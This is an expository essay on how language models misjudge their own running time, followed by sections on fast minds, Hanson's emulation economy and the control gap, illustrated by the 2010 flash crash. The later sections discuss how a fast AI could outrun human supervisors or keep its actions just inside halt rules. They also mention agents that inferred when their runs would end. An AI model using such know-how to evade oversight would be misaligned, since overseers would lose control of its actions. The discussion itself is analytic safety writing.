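A mind that plans around slow experiments needs to know how long its own thinking takes. In the example of the two experimental designs, an hour of analysis was worth doing at a ratio of 500 because it delayed the laboratory by only 7.2 seconds. A mind that believed the analysis would take an hour by the clock would skip it. Language models make similar errors, often expecting their work to take far longer than it does, as if a person were doing it. The newest models do better, mainly when they can read a clock.

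### Estimates for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them from the request to the end of the reply. The tasks included programming, debugging, summaries, puzzles and short stories, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds. Two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, ran on OpenAI's servers. The other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are much smaller open models that ran on Garikaparthi's own processors.

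| Model | Median estimate, as a multiple of the true time | Correct on 26 hard pairs of tasks | Correct on the 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 58% | 55% |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 46% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 54% | 45% |

The paper's abstract says the models overestimate by 4 to 7 times, a looser summary than these medians. That range matches the average ratios for the two OpenAI models, 4.41 and 7.03, which are raised by a few very large overestimates. The small models guessed too low more often than too high, so the range doesn't describe them.

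GPT-5's estimates correlated only moderately with the true times (0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The small models' estimates had no reliable relation to the true times. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.15 times the true duration for trivial tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones.

The pairs in the table tested whether a model could identify which of two tasks would take it longer. Models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other and simple rules of thumb were enough. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 hard pairs. In 11 of them, the task labelled harder finished sooner, usually because it needed a short, structured answer while the easier task needed free writing. For example, a task on a medical report, labelled hard, took 15.1 seconds, while a short story, labelled easy, took 22.2 seconds.

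GPT-5 got two of those 11 pairs right, which suggests that it judged duration by difficulty, though 11 pairs are too few to establish much. A model that guessed at random would do that badly about 3 per cent of the time. If all four models in the test had guessed at random, the chance that at least one would do that badly is about one in eight. Some of the pairs were also nearly tied, and in one the harder-looking task took slightly longer on average.

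Models were no better at estimating how long a task took after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but the close match was probably a coincidence, since its estimates did not track the true times.

The last experiment gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer jobs, such as building a web page or debugging a project, with tools for running code. GPT-5 finished all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, after predicting they would take 5.9 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o finished only two. The other four ran for about ten minutes each, and it had predicted 0.4 to 2 times the true duration. The paper's summary that agents' estimates were 5 to 10 times off therefore fits most of GPT-5's runs but not GPT-4o's long ones. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that the ten-minute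 runs had taken half a minute or less.

The study covers only six jobs and two models, and OpenAI has since released several more capable models. It is still useful because it timed replies in conversations without a clock, which shows what a model does when it has to guess.

### Why a model doesn't know its own speed

A model learns from text that people wrote, and they write about how long tasks take them. That text contains many examples of a report taking an afternoon. Until recently, hardly any text recorded how long a language model took to write one, and that time depends on the model and the machine it runs on.

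Garikaparthi points out that a model can know human durations from training and can receive the current time in its instructions, but it can't observe its own speed or how much time has passed since it began a reply. Batching and fast modes change that speed without changing the text. If a model had learned its speed at 40 tokens a second, it would overestimate its writing time by a factor of 25 on a chip that produced 1,000.

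The problem also appears when the amount of reasoning changes. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.78 times the true duration at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.78 times at its highest. The ratio fell because more reasoning made the tasks take longer, bringing them closer to the human-sized estimates, not because GPT-5 had learned to time itself better. Qwen3-8B underestimated instead. When it reasoned first, it wrote three to five times as many tokens but didn't allow for them, and its median estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the true time.

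To estimate how long a task will take, an agent, a model that works in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, must predict how long its tools will run as well as how fast it will write. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that running tools took between 54 and 73 per cent of agents' clock time, depending on the model. Writing speed also varied between runs, typically by 16 to 26 per cent of its average.

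### Tokens as a stand-in for seconds

A model could still use the amount of text as a rough clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the Token-Time Hypothesis. If each token takes *v* seconds to produce, a reply of *n* tokens takes *n* × *v* seconds. The rule fails for the user's messages, because ten words might have taken ten seconds to type or an hour to decide on, and a long document might have taken one second to paste.

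To test the idea, the researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. In the conditions without timestamps, they told the models that the same system had written both replies at the same speed, so the longer reply was always the right answer. Other conditions included timestamps, some of them deliberately misleading. These made the longer reply appear to have taken less time, so the shorter reply counted as correct.

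| Information given with the conversations | Two small models | Two large models | Two models trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67–80% | 84–91% | 88–92% |
| Token counts | 93–99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Timestamps that fit the lengths | 77–81% | 93–97% | 99% |
| Timestamps that contradict the lengths | 27–48% | 74–83% | 98–99% |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13–16% | 40–49% | 94–99% |

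Guessing would give 50 per cent. The small models scored far below that in the last row, so they usually judged time by length and chose the longer reply, even though the timestamps showed that it had taken less time. The reasoning models almost always followed the timestamps.

The test does not show that a model can tell how long its own replies take, because the models were reading other systems' conversations. In the first two rows, they only had to know that more text takes longer to produce, which requires no experience with computers.

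Wang and colleagues then asked the same six models 2,017 questions, with and without an added sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. Urgency shortened the answers by an average of 10.6 per cent on common-sense questions, 8.4 per cent on school mathematics and 5.5 per cent on graduate-level science. Accuracy barely changed on the easier questions and rose slightly on the science questions, by 4 percentage points at most. Wang and colleagues describe this behaviour as temporal empathy, but they also offer a simpler explanation. Words like "quick" and "brief" often occur together in text, so a model might shorten its answer without connecting length to time.

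In their last experiment, a game called BombRush, a model moved through a grid of 64 squares to find a hidden bomb, guided by signals giving the bomb's direction and distance. The model had 300 seconds, and each token it wrote used up a fixed amount of that time. It saw the time remaining at each step. Two of the four models tested, Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less as time ran out. But all four wrote more per step, on average, than in a version with no bomb and no time limit. Llama-70B averaged 287 tokens per step with the time limit and 238 without it.

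Few models mention the trade-off in their reasoning. Llama-70B mentioned urgency in 64 per cent of cases but noted in only 2 per cent that shorter reasoning would save time. In a harder version, the bomb moved and the model had to use a turn to locate it. QwQ-32B then mentioned the trade-off in about half of its reasoning, up from 7 per cent. Perhaps having to choose explicitly between looking and moving made it also consider the time its thinking took.

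### Agents that work for minutes or hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure that combines AI and time, the "time horizon" of a model. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. A model with a horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, or need a day. If the task were all thinking, a mind that thinks 500 times as fast as a person would need less than a minute.

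In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how well agents judge the time their own work takes. They ran three recent agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and attempts to reproduce research. Each agent had to forecast how long a task would take it, work on a task for a requested time, and estimate how long a finished run had taken. The agents could check a clock while they worked.

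The table gives typical errors as factors, so an error of 2 means that the answer was typically twice or half the right one.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error of a forecast | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in working for the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
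| Typical error afterwards, with clock readings in the transcript | about 1.4 | 1.07 | under 1.1 |
| Typical error afterwards, without them | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |

Fable, Astra and Sol each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runs took 13, 10 and 6 minutes. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Fable's and Astra's forecasts were only about 1.3 and 1.4 times too long on average, much closer than GPT-5's in Garikaparthi's study. We can't tell from the two studies how much of that difference is progress, because the newer agents worked for minutes instead of seconds, and guesses on a human timescale are less wrong for longer tasks.

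The newer models seem to distinguish their own time from a person's. In a preliminary study, an earlier Fable model estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Sol still overestimated its own time about threefold.

Working for a requested time was a separate skill from forecasting, one that Astra had and Fable mostly lacked. When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable generally worked until it judged the task finished, though it followed the request much more closely on open-ended work, such as optimising a program. Running Fable and Astra in the software built for each other changed little, so most of the difference comes from the models.

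An agent can also finish on time without making good use of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that had ended on schedule on tasks other than plain questions. In 11 the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then gone to sleep until the time was up. This sleep is a kind of suspended waiting, but the agent used it to meet an instruction to work. Fable also wasted time when asked to spend 75 seconds on a science question. It had its answer after about 20 seconds and then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

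Sleeping may be reasonable when there is nothing left to do. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the agent scored the same on the longest request as on the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times as long. It scored higher on the longest request for only about a quarter of the tasks.

Extra time helps more on work with no natural end. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering problems, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. A better solution always scored higher. All six models tested at different limits did better with more time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95 per cent of the limit on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86 per cent and Fable 5.1 used 65. In 91 per cent of attempts, the agent submitted before the limit cut it off. Each Claude model stopped after about the same share of the time whatever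 the limit, so they did respond to the time available.

Using more of the allowed time didn't guarantee the best result. At the full time limit, Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 per cent and Astra scored 44.2 per cent. The OpenAI models scored highest when the limits were short.

Some early stops look like plain misjudgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each had to produce a research paper and could check the clock, their computing budget and their spending at any time. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A model that writes 40 tokens a second produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinking at speaking pace. At that rate, seven hours is equivalent to about 84 hours of human thought,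 or two working weeks. The paper attributes the misjudgment to agents learning from human data, which leaves them with a poor idea of what they can do in an hour.

### Judging when information is out of date

An agent also needs a sense of time to know when to look something up again. It may need to check a share price again after three minutes, but not the radius of the Earth after a year. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a question that depended on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer from what it already had or look the information up again, and the test includes only the 3,016 cases in which they clearly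 agreed.

The score is the average of two percentages: how often the model used the tool when people thought it should, and how often it refrained when they thought it didn't need to. A model that always or never uses the tool scores 50 per cent.

Without timestamps, the text didn't include the length of the gap, and the best of 18 models scored just over 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none reached 65 per cent. Most models used the tool more often in every case, including those where people thought it pointless. Stating the length of the gap outright, so that the models didn't have to subtract one time from another, made little difference, though a few models gained between 1 and 4 per cent.

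The models appear to have used the length of the conversation instead of the time elapsed. They looked things up more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. Fewer than 4 per cent of the reasoning texts written by six Qwen models contained a timestamp. Many models can subtract dates when asked, but they rarely did so in these conversations, where nobody asked them to.

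The same habit would mislead a very fast mind. At a ratio of 500, a day's thinking takes less than three minutes by the clock. If the mind judged the age of a weather report by how much it had thought since reading it, it would check again hundreds of times more often than necessary. It could also copy human habits from its training and wait a day of clock time before checking, but then it would do 500 days' thinking on old information.

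### Worlds that move while the model thinks

In most tests and most training, the environment doesn't change while the model reasons, so the model loses nothing by reasoning for a long time, as in chess without a clock. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built versions of three video games that continue while the model reasons. Their system, AgileThinker, runs one process that reasons at length and a faster one that reads the first one's unfinished reasoning and decides what to do now. They report that the combination did better than either process alone as the games became harder and faster.

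*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to decide for itself how to trade off thinking longer against moving in time. The model played Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. The games advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. It had time to think when the games updated every 400 tokens, but almost none when they updated every 50.

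A model that had trained only on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97 per cent of its reward as the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. Schneider and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They kept the game running while the model reasoned, showed the model each new state in the middle of its reasoning, and started with a long interval that they gradually shortened. The table shows the reward in Snake, on the kinds of task the model had trained on, as they added each change to the previous ones.

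| Training | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game runs on | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Model also sees updates while it reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Interval also shrinks gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Seeing updates helped most when the model had time to use them. Updates raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens, but added 5 points or less at the two faster settings, where the improvement came mainly from the gradual schedule. On a type of Snake task the model had not trained on, the full method scored 0.89 at 200 tokens and 0.60 at 50, so the skill only partly carried over.

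AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison and lost more than half its reward at the shortest interval. But Schneider and colleagues built their version on a small model trained on games that waited for its moves. A stronger model might do much better with the same design.

Because the game counts time in tokens, these agents never had to learn how many seconds a token takes. Outside the game, that number can change. If something in the world changes every five seconds, a model that writes 40 tokens a second can write 200 tokens between changes, and the same model in a mode that writes 1,000 tokens a second can write 5,000. A model that had learned to keep its reasoning short at 40 tokens a second would still do so in the faster mode and leave most of the extra tokens unused. To adapt, it would have to work out from the changes themselves how many tokens it could now write between them.

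### Wrong estimates and the experience of time

These experiments measure models' behaviour and their judgements of duration, so they don't show whether a model feels time pass. A judgement of duration can be wrong without changing the experience, as with the woman in Mogensen's example who underestimated the length of her pain. Even if GPT-4o had experiences, its estimate of 42 seconds for an 8-second task would be no reason to think the task had felt long.

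An accurate estimate proves just as little about whether a model felt the time pass. Someone who wakes from surgery can look at a clock and say how long the operation took without having felt any of it. Sol's estimates after the fact were within about 7 per cent when the transcript contained clock readings, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found many agents searching their own transcripts for such readings.

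Some papers use wording that suggests more than their experiments show. Garikaparthi concludes that models have "zero temporal proprioception", by analogy with people's sense of where their limbs are. The experiments support this if it means that a model has no access to its own running time. Wang and colleagues say that models can perceive the passage of time, but their main evidence is that models know longer texts take longer to write.

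We also can't tell from these errors whether a model has experiences. A model that lived through something with every token would still lack information about how many seconds a token took, just as a person who had always lived at 500 times human speed and never seen a clock could not say how long a second was. A model without experiences would make the same mistakes for the same reason.

### Clocks, budgets and training

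The reported remedies differ in what they improve.

| Remedy | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A tool that gives the elapsed time | Estimates after a run become almost exact (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) |
| Clock readings left in the transcript | Sol's typical error falls from 5.4 to 1.07 (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) |
| Timestamps on messages | Best score on when to look things up again rises from about 55% to under 65% (Cheng and colleagues) |
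| A general reminder that time passes | Little or none (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Detailed rules with examples | A large gain for a few reasoning models, little for most (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Telling the model how wrong one estimate was | GPT-5's average overestimate falls from 13.2 times to 2.3, on different tasks (Garikaparthi) |
| Training on people's choices about when to look things up | Large gains in five small models (Cheng and colleagues) |
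| Training in a game that doesn't wait | Reward in Snake at the fastest setting rises from 0.02 to 0.85 (Schneider and colleagues) |

A clock lets an agent measure how much time has passed, but only if the agent checks it. Asked to take 75 seconds on one hard question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, counted its 75 seconds from there and answered after 15 minutes. An agent also has to know how to act on the time, which is why timestamps helped so little with deciding whether to look something up.

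The apparent improvement after feedback may only mean that the later tasks were easier to estimate, because the five tasks after the feedback were different from the five before it. GPT-5 still misjudged individual tasks by factors of 2 to 4. A model that knows it overestimates fourfold could divide its next guess by four, but GPT-5 did not do this reliably.

Stated time budgets have mixed effects because some models follow them much more closely than others. Astra worked for at least 95 per cent of the requested time in 97 per cent of its runs, but Fable did so in only 45 per cent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that the ability to follow a budget comes from training that rewards a model for following instructions about time, but they didn't test this. They also warn that an agent could misuse control over its running time. They cite an investigation of agents that used an outside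 signal to work out when their runs would end. These agents were apparently from OpenAI's internal runs.

Training has produced the largest gains in behaviour, though only in small models and narrow settings. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and tested them on scenarios not used in training. Nobody has reported a similar test on the largest models. One training method taught a model to follow people's views on when information becomes outdated, and the other taught it how much to think between the moves of a game. Neither taught a model to predict its own running time in seconds.

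Garikaparthi recommends that builders of agents not rely on the model for forecasts at all. They could record how long each kind of task has taken, look the figure up, and enforce limits with an outside timer. Such records go out of date when the model's speed changes, so it would be better to store the number of tokens and the time spent on tools separately. If a kind of task usually takes 12,000 tokens and 400 seconds of running tools, the forecast at 40 tokens a second is 300 + 400 = 700 seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, it is 12 + 400 = 412 seconds, so a model that writes 25 times as fast finishes the task only 1.7 times as fast.

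A model could do this calculation itself if it knew its current speed, but its speed isn't normally in the text it processes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave it to future work to test whether telling agents how fast they are running would improve their estimates.

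## Working with people who reply hundreds of times more slowly

A mind that knows how long its own work takes still has to allow for how slowly people reply. If a colleague answers a message in ten minutes, a mind at a ratio of 500 waits about three and a half days of its own time for the answer. The colleague has the opposite problem, because the mind can do two working weeks' worth of thinking in the ten minutes before she looks at her screen again.

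### A conversation at a ratio of 500

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers in conversation at about 200 milliseconds, although producing speech takes more than 600. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply before the other person has finished. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, they start about midway through the other person's turn, which lasts just under two seconds on average.

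The gap between turns in conversation varies between languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a study of replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, in which Japanese speakers had the shortest average gap and Danish speakers the longest. *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages.

| Part of a conversation | Clock time | The mind's own time at a ratio of 500 |
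|---|---|---|
| Average gap, Japanese speakers | 7 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
| Usual gap | 0.2 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Average gap, Danish speakers | 0.47 seconds | 3 minutes 54 seconds |
| One word, at 150 words a minute | 0.4 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A four-second answer | 4 seconds | 33 minutes 20 seconds |

The mind can wait for the last word, think for 100 seconds of its own time and still answer without an unusual pause, so it doesn't need to plan its reply while it listens. Its answer has to last about four seconds of the person's time, because the person couldn't follow much faster speech. The mind would probably compose the words, hand them to speech software and turn to something else, or wait in some other way, such as suspension.

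The mind could also talk to other people in the meantime. If each exchange consists of a four-second remark from the person, a four-second reply and two ordinary gaps of 0.2 seconds, it takes 8.4 seconds, or 70 minutes of the mind's own time. A mind that needs one minute of thought for each exchange can keep up about 70 conversations at once, as long as too many people don't finish speaking at the same time.

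None of this makes any one conversation shorter. Two people who each take ten minutes to read a message and reply need 200 minutes for ten exchanges. If a fast mind replaces one of them, its share takes 12 seconds, but the other person still needs 100 minutes. Two fast minds would finish in 24 seconds.

The mind can save time by asking for fewer replies. Six questions sent one at a time, with ten minutes for each answer, take an hour, which is nearly 21 days for the mind. If a person can answer all six together in 20 minutes, the wait falls to about a week. The mind could save more time by announcing what it will do unless someone objects within the hour, but silence might only mean that nobody has read the message.

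### A society of mixed speeds

Emulations could change speed to work with slower partners. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, from roughly a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A subjective hour would then cost about the same at any speed in that range, so the choice of speed would depend on other considerations. He expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed.

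Some emulations would run extremely slowly because that costs less. AI Impacts gives his middle estimate for the slowest as a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Emulations who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to form clusters, each about eight times faster than the one below. A mind running 500 times as fast as a human would be about three clusters above human speed, since 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. *Fast Em Bosses* adds that emulations who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed, and that an emulation could move to faster hardware temporarily to meet with a faster one.

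Suppose a worker running at a ratio of 500 has a meeting with a manager running at 4,000, and the meeting lasts an hour for both of them. If the worker speeds up to match the manager, the meeting takes 0.9 seconds by the clock. If the manager slows down instead, it takes 7.2 seconds, and everyone else who needs the manager has to wait longer. The meeting takes about the same amount of computing either way. A human can't speed up, so a faster mind has to slow down to meet with a human.

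Hanson expects managers and programmers to be fast because their work requires a lot of coordination. A manager who runs eight times faster than the workers costs as much and thinks as much as eight managers at the workers' speed, but doesn't have to consult seven others. *Fast Em Bosses* suggests that one very fast emulation might fill the top thousand or more management posts in a large organisation, but a single mind is less well suited to some of the jobs and loses time switching between them. Emulations might also sleep at high speed to miss less work. A worker who slept for eight hours at eight times working speed would be away from colleagues for only one of their hours.

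A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a discussion of one of Hanson's talks, doubts that such firms would need any bosses. The commenter argues that a firm that can create a worker for each task and end that worker afterwards will look less like a pyramid and more like a computer program. That might suit tasks that are already defined, but someone still has to divide up the work.

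### Economics and guesses about human nature

The conclusions about clusters, meetings and fast managers rest mostly on costs, signal delays and the benefits of coordination. They would apply to many kinds of mind that had to pay for computing, if the cost of running a mind really is proportional to its speed. Hanson's conclusions about social rank are more speculative. He argues that faster emulations will tend to be richer, win arguments and hold leading positions, so others will regard them as superior, "at least by our status cues." He expects the clusters to become social classes, and workers to let their bosses inspect their emotions while the bosses hide their own.

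These are guesses about how people respond to rank, applied to copies of people. Hanson assumes that an emulation keeps the mental habits of the person it copies, so the guesses are at least reasonable for emulations. A mind with a different design might not care who was faster.

His forecast for humans depends on similar guesses. He expects them to lose their wages but become rich from their investments, and to live on the margins of the new society. He compares them to today's retirees, whom "we rarely kill or steal from." Emulations would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. The comparison is reassuring only if emulations keep the human feelings and institutions that protect retirees.

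Hanson also considers weighting votes by speed, though he says this would require intrusive monitoring. If the rule covered humans too, one mind running at 500 times human speed would have as many votes as 500 people.

Economic reasoning also suggests that minds might run too fast. In a negotiation, each side gains by thinking faster than the other, but if both speed up equally, both pay for the extra speed and neither gains. Hanson lists excessively fast emulations among the likely market failures of the world he imagines.

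### The gaps of control and deliberation

In his review of faster computing, Sandberg describes how, as computers speed up, a computation can outpace both the people or systems that control it and the people deciding what it is for.

The control gap appears whenever someone has to react. If a supervisor presses a stop button one second after seeing a warning, a mind running 500 times faster than the supervisor has had more than eight minutes of subjective time to continue. An automatic switch could stop it much sooner, so better engineering can narrow the gap.

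An automatic switch does less for the deliberation gap, because people first have to agree on what should trigger it. The mind lives through about 42 years between a committee's monthly meetings, and 1,000 years while a legislature takes two years to pass a law. People could ask a fast mind to do the deliberating, but they would give up part of the decision. People often work out what they want by arguing about it, and the mind might reach a conclusion they would not have reached themselves.

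In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes illustrating this asymmetry with a slowed-down video in which a crowd barely moves. He asks people to imagine AI systems that think and act 10 million times faster than humans, and says that people would seem like plants or rocks to such systems. He had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the video to about half. All of them seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and those who saw the video seemed to spend much longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. These were Critch's impressions from his own conversations, not results from a controlled test.

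Commenters dispute the numbers. The figure of 10 million appears to come from dividing a processor's billion ticks a second by a neuron's hundred firings a second, which compares components rather than trains of thought. One commenter calculated from the camera's frame rate that the video was slowed about 26 times, not 100. At a ratio of 500, the crowd would move about 19 times more slowly than in the video.

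Other commenters object that Critch's argument ignores the slowness of machinery, and that an AI that needed people's help would have to wait for them. One reply in the discussion is that a fast mind could call thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. For a mind running 500 times faster than people and spending a subjective minute on each exchange, the number is closer to 70, which would still be enough to keep a good deal of physical work going.

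### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading shows the control gap on a smaller scale. Trading programs aren't minds, but they buy and sell faster than their supervisors can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staff of the two US market regulators. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

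CNNMoney's account of the official findings explains how the fall in prices reinforced itself. A program was selling a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows a share index. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast, bought many of them at first. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster. But traders who sell the same contracts to one another also add to the volume, so high volume didn't mean that there were plenty of willing buyers. Buyers became scarce, and the fall spread from the contracts to individual shares.

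The futures exchange's safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. The pause gave other traders' programs time to place new orders, but it was hardly long enough for people to work out what was happening.

The stock market had had automatic halts since 1988, but the SEC says the fall was not broad enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a single share if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Two years later it approved a system that prevents trades outside a moving price band, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The table gives the current rules from the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, with the subjective time each would give a mind at a ratio of 500.

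| What happens | Result | The mind's own time |
|---|---|---|
| A share's price reaches the edge of its band | 15 seconds to move back | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| It doesn't move back | Trading in that share pauses for 5 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes | 5 days 5 hours |
| The index falls 20% in a day | All trading stops until the next day | about 26 days to the 4 p.m. close, if the halt begins at 2:45 p.m. |

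A fall like the one in 2010 would now pass the 7 per cent threshold for a trading halt. A five-minute pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but it gives a mind running 500 times as fast more than a working week to think. The halt narrows the control gap by preventing trades, although it does not reduce the difference in thinking speed.

### Remedies and their costs

A halt can also do harm. Markets Media, a trade publication, reports that pauses in trading a single share sometimes made its price harder to see and kept it from recovering after a sharp fall. Designers must also choose how easily an alarm should trigger a halt. If a mind takes 10,000 actions a day and an alarm stops it for five minutes whenever an action looks unusual, flagging 1 per cent of actions would stop it for 8 hours 20 minutes a day.

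The main objection to halts is that they catch only what their designers foresaw. The rules in force in May 2010 were designed for a broad fall in the market, so they did not stop a sudden collapse in particular shares. Under the June 2010 rule, a share that fell 9 per cent every five minutes would have lost about two thirds of its value in an hour without triggering a pause. People could notice a fall that slow and intervene, but a fast mind that knew the rule might find less visible ways to stay within it. A vaguer trigger, such as any unusual activity, would catch more surprises but also cause more false alarms.

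Delaying a mind's actions reduces the need for foresight. A laboratory could delay a mind's orders by an hour so that people have a chance to cancel them. This works for ordering chemicals, but an airbag that waited for approval would be useless. A delay also protects people only if someone uses it to check the orders. People can also undo some actions afterwards. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges and FINRA, which regulates American brokers, cancelled trades whose prices had moved by 60 per cent or more, but nobody can undo the destruction of a cell culture.

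People could also supervise the mind through a chain of slower minds. With Hanson's spacing, a person would supervise a mind running at eight times human speed, which would supervise one at 64 times, which would supervise the original mind at 500 times. Each supervisor would have to rely on summaries or samples, because the mind below would do about eight times as much thinking. If each of the two intermediate minds passed on 90 per cent of the serious problems below it, the person would learn of about 81 per cent of them. In Hanson's firms, by contrast, bosses think faster than their workers. A supervisor as fast as the mind would miss less, but people would then depend on a second fast mind that they couldn't follow either.

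Rules decided in advance address the deliberation gap most directly, because people can argue for as long as they need before the mind starts work. The trading halts work this way, since regulators debate the thresholds over months and computers apply them in moments. But detailed rules go out of date, and general ones leave the mind to interpret them. If the mind must stop and ask in any doubtful case, it again has to wait for a human reply. If it asked ten such questions a day and each answer took ten minutes, it would spend 100 minutes a day waiting.

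All these remedies slow down whoever adopts them. A commenter on Critch's post argues that AI systems that can avoid relying on people will have an advantage over those that can't, and companies that remove human checks gain a similar advantage. A halt also achieves little if trading can continue elsewhere. During the flash crash, some exchanges stopped or slowed trading in certain shares while others kept trading them, sometimes at drastically lower prices. Market-wide halts now apply to every US stock and futures exchange at once.
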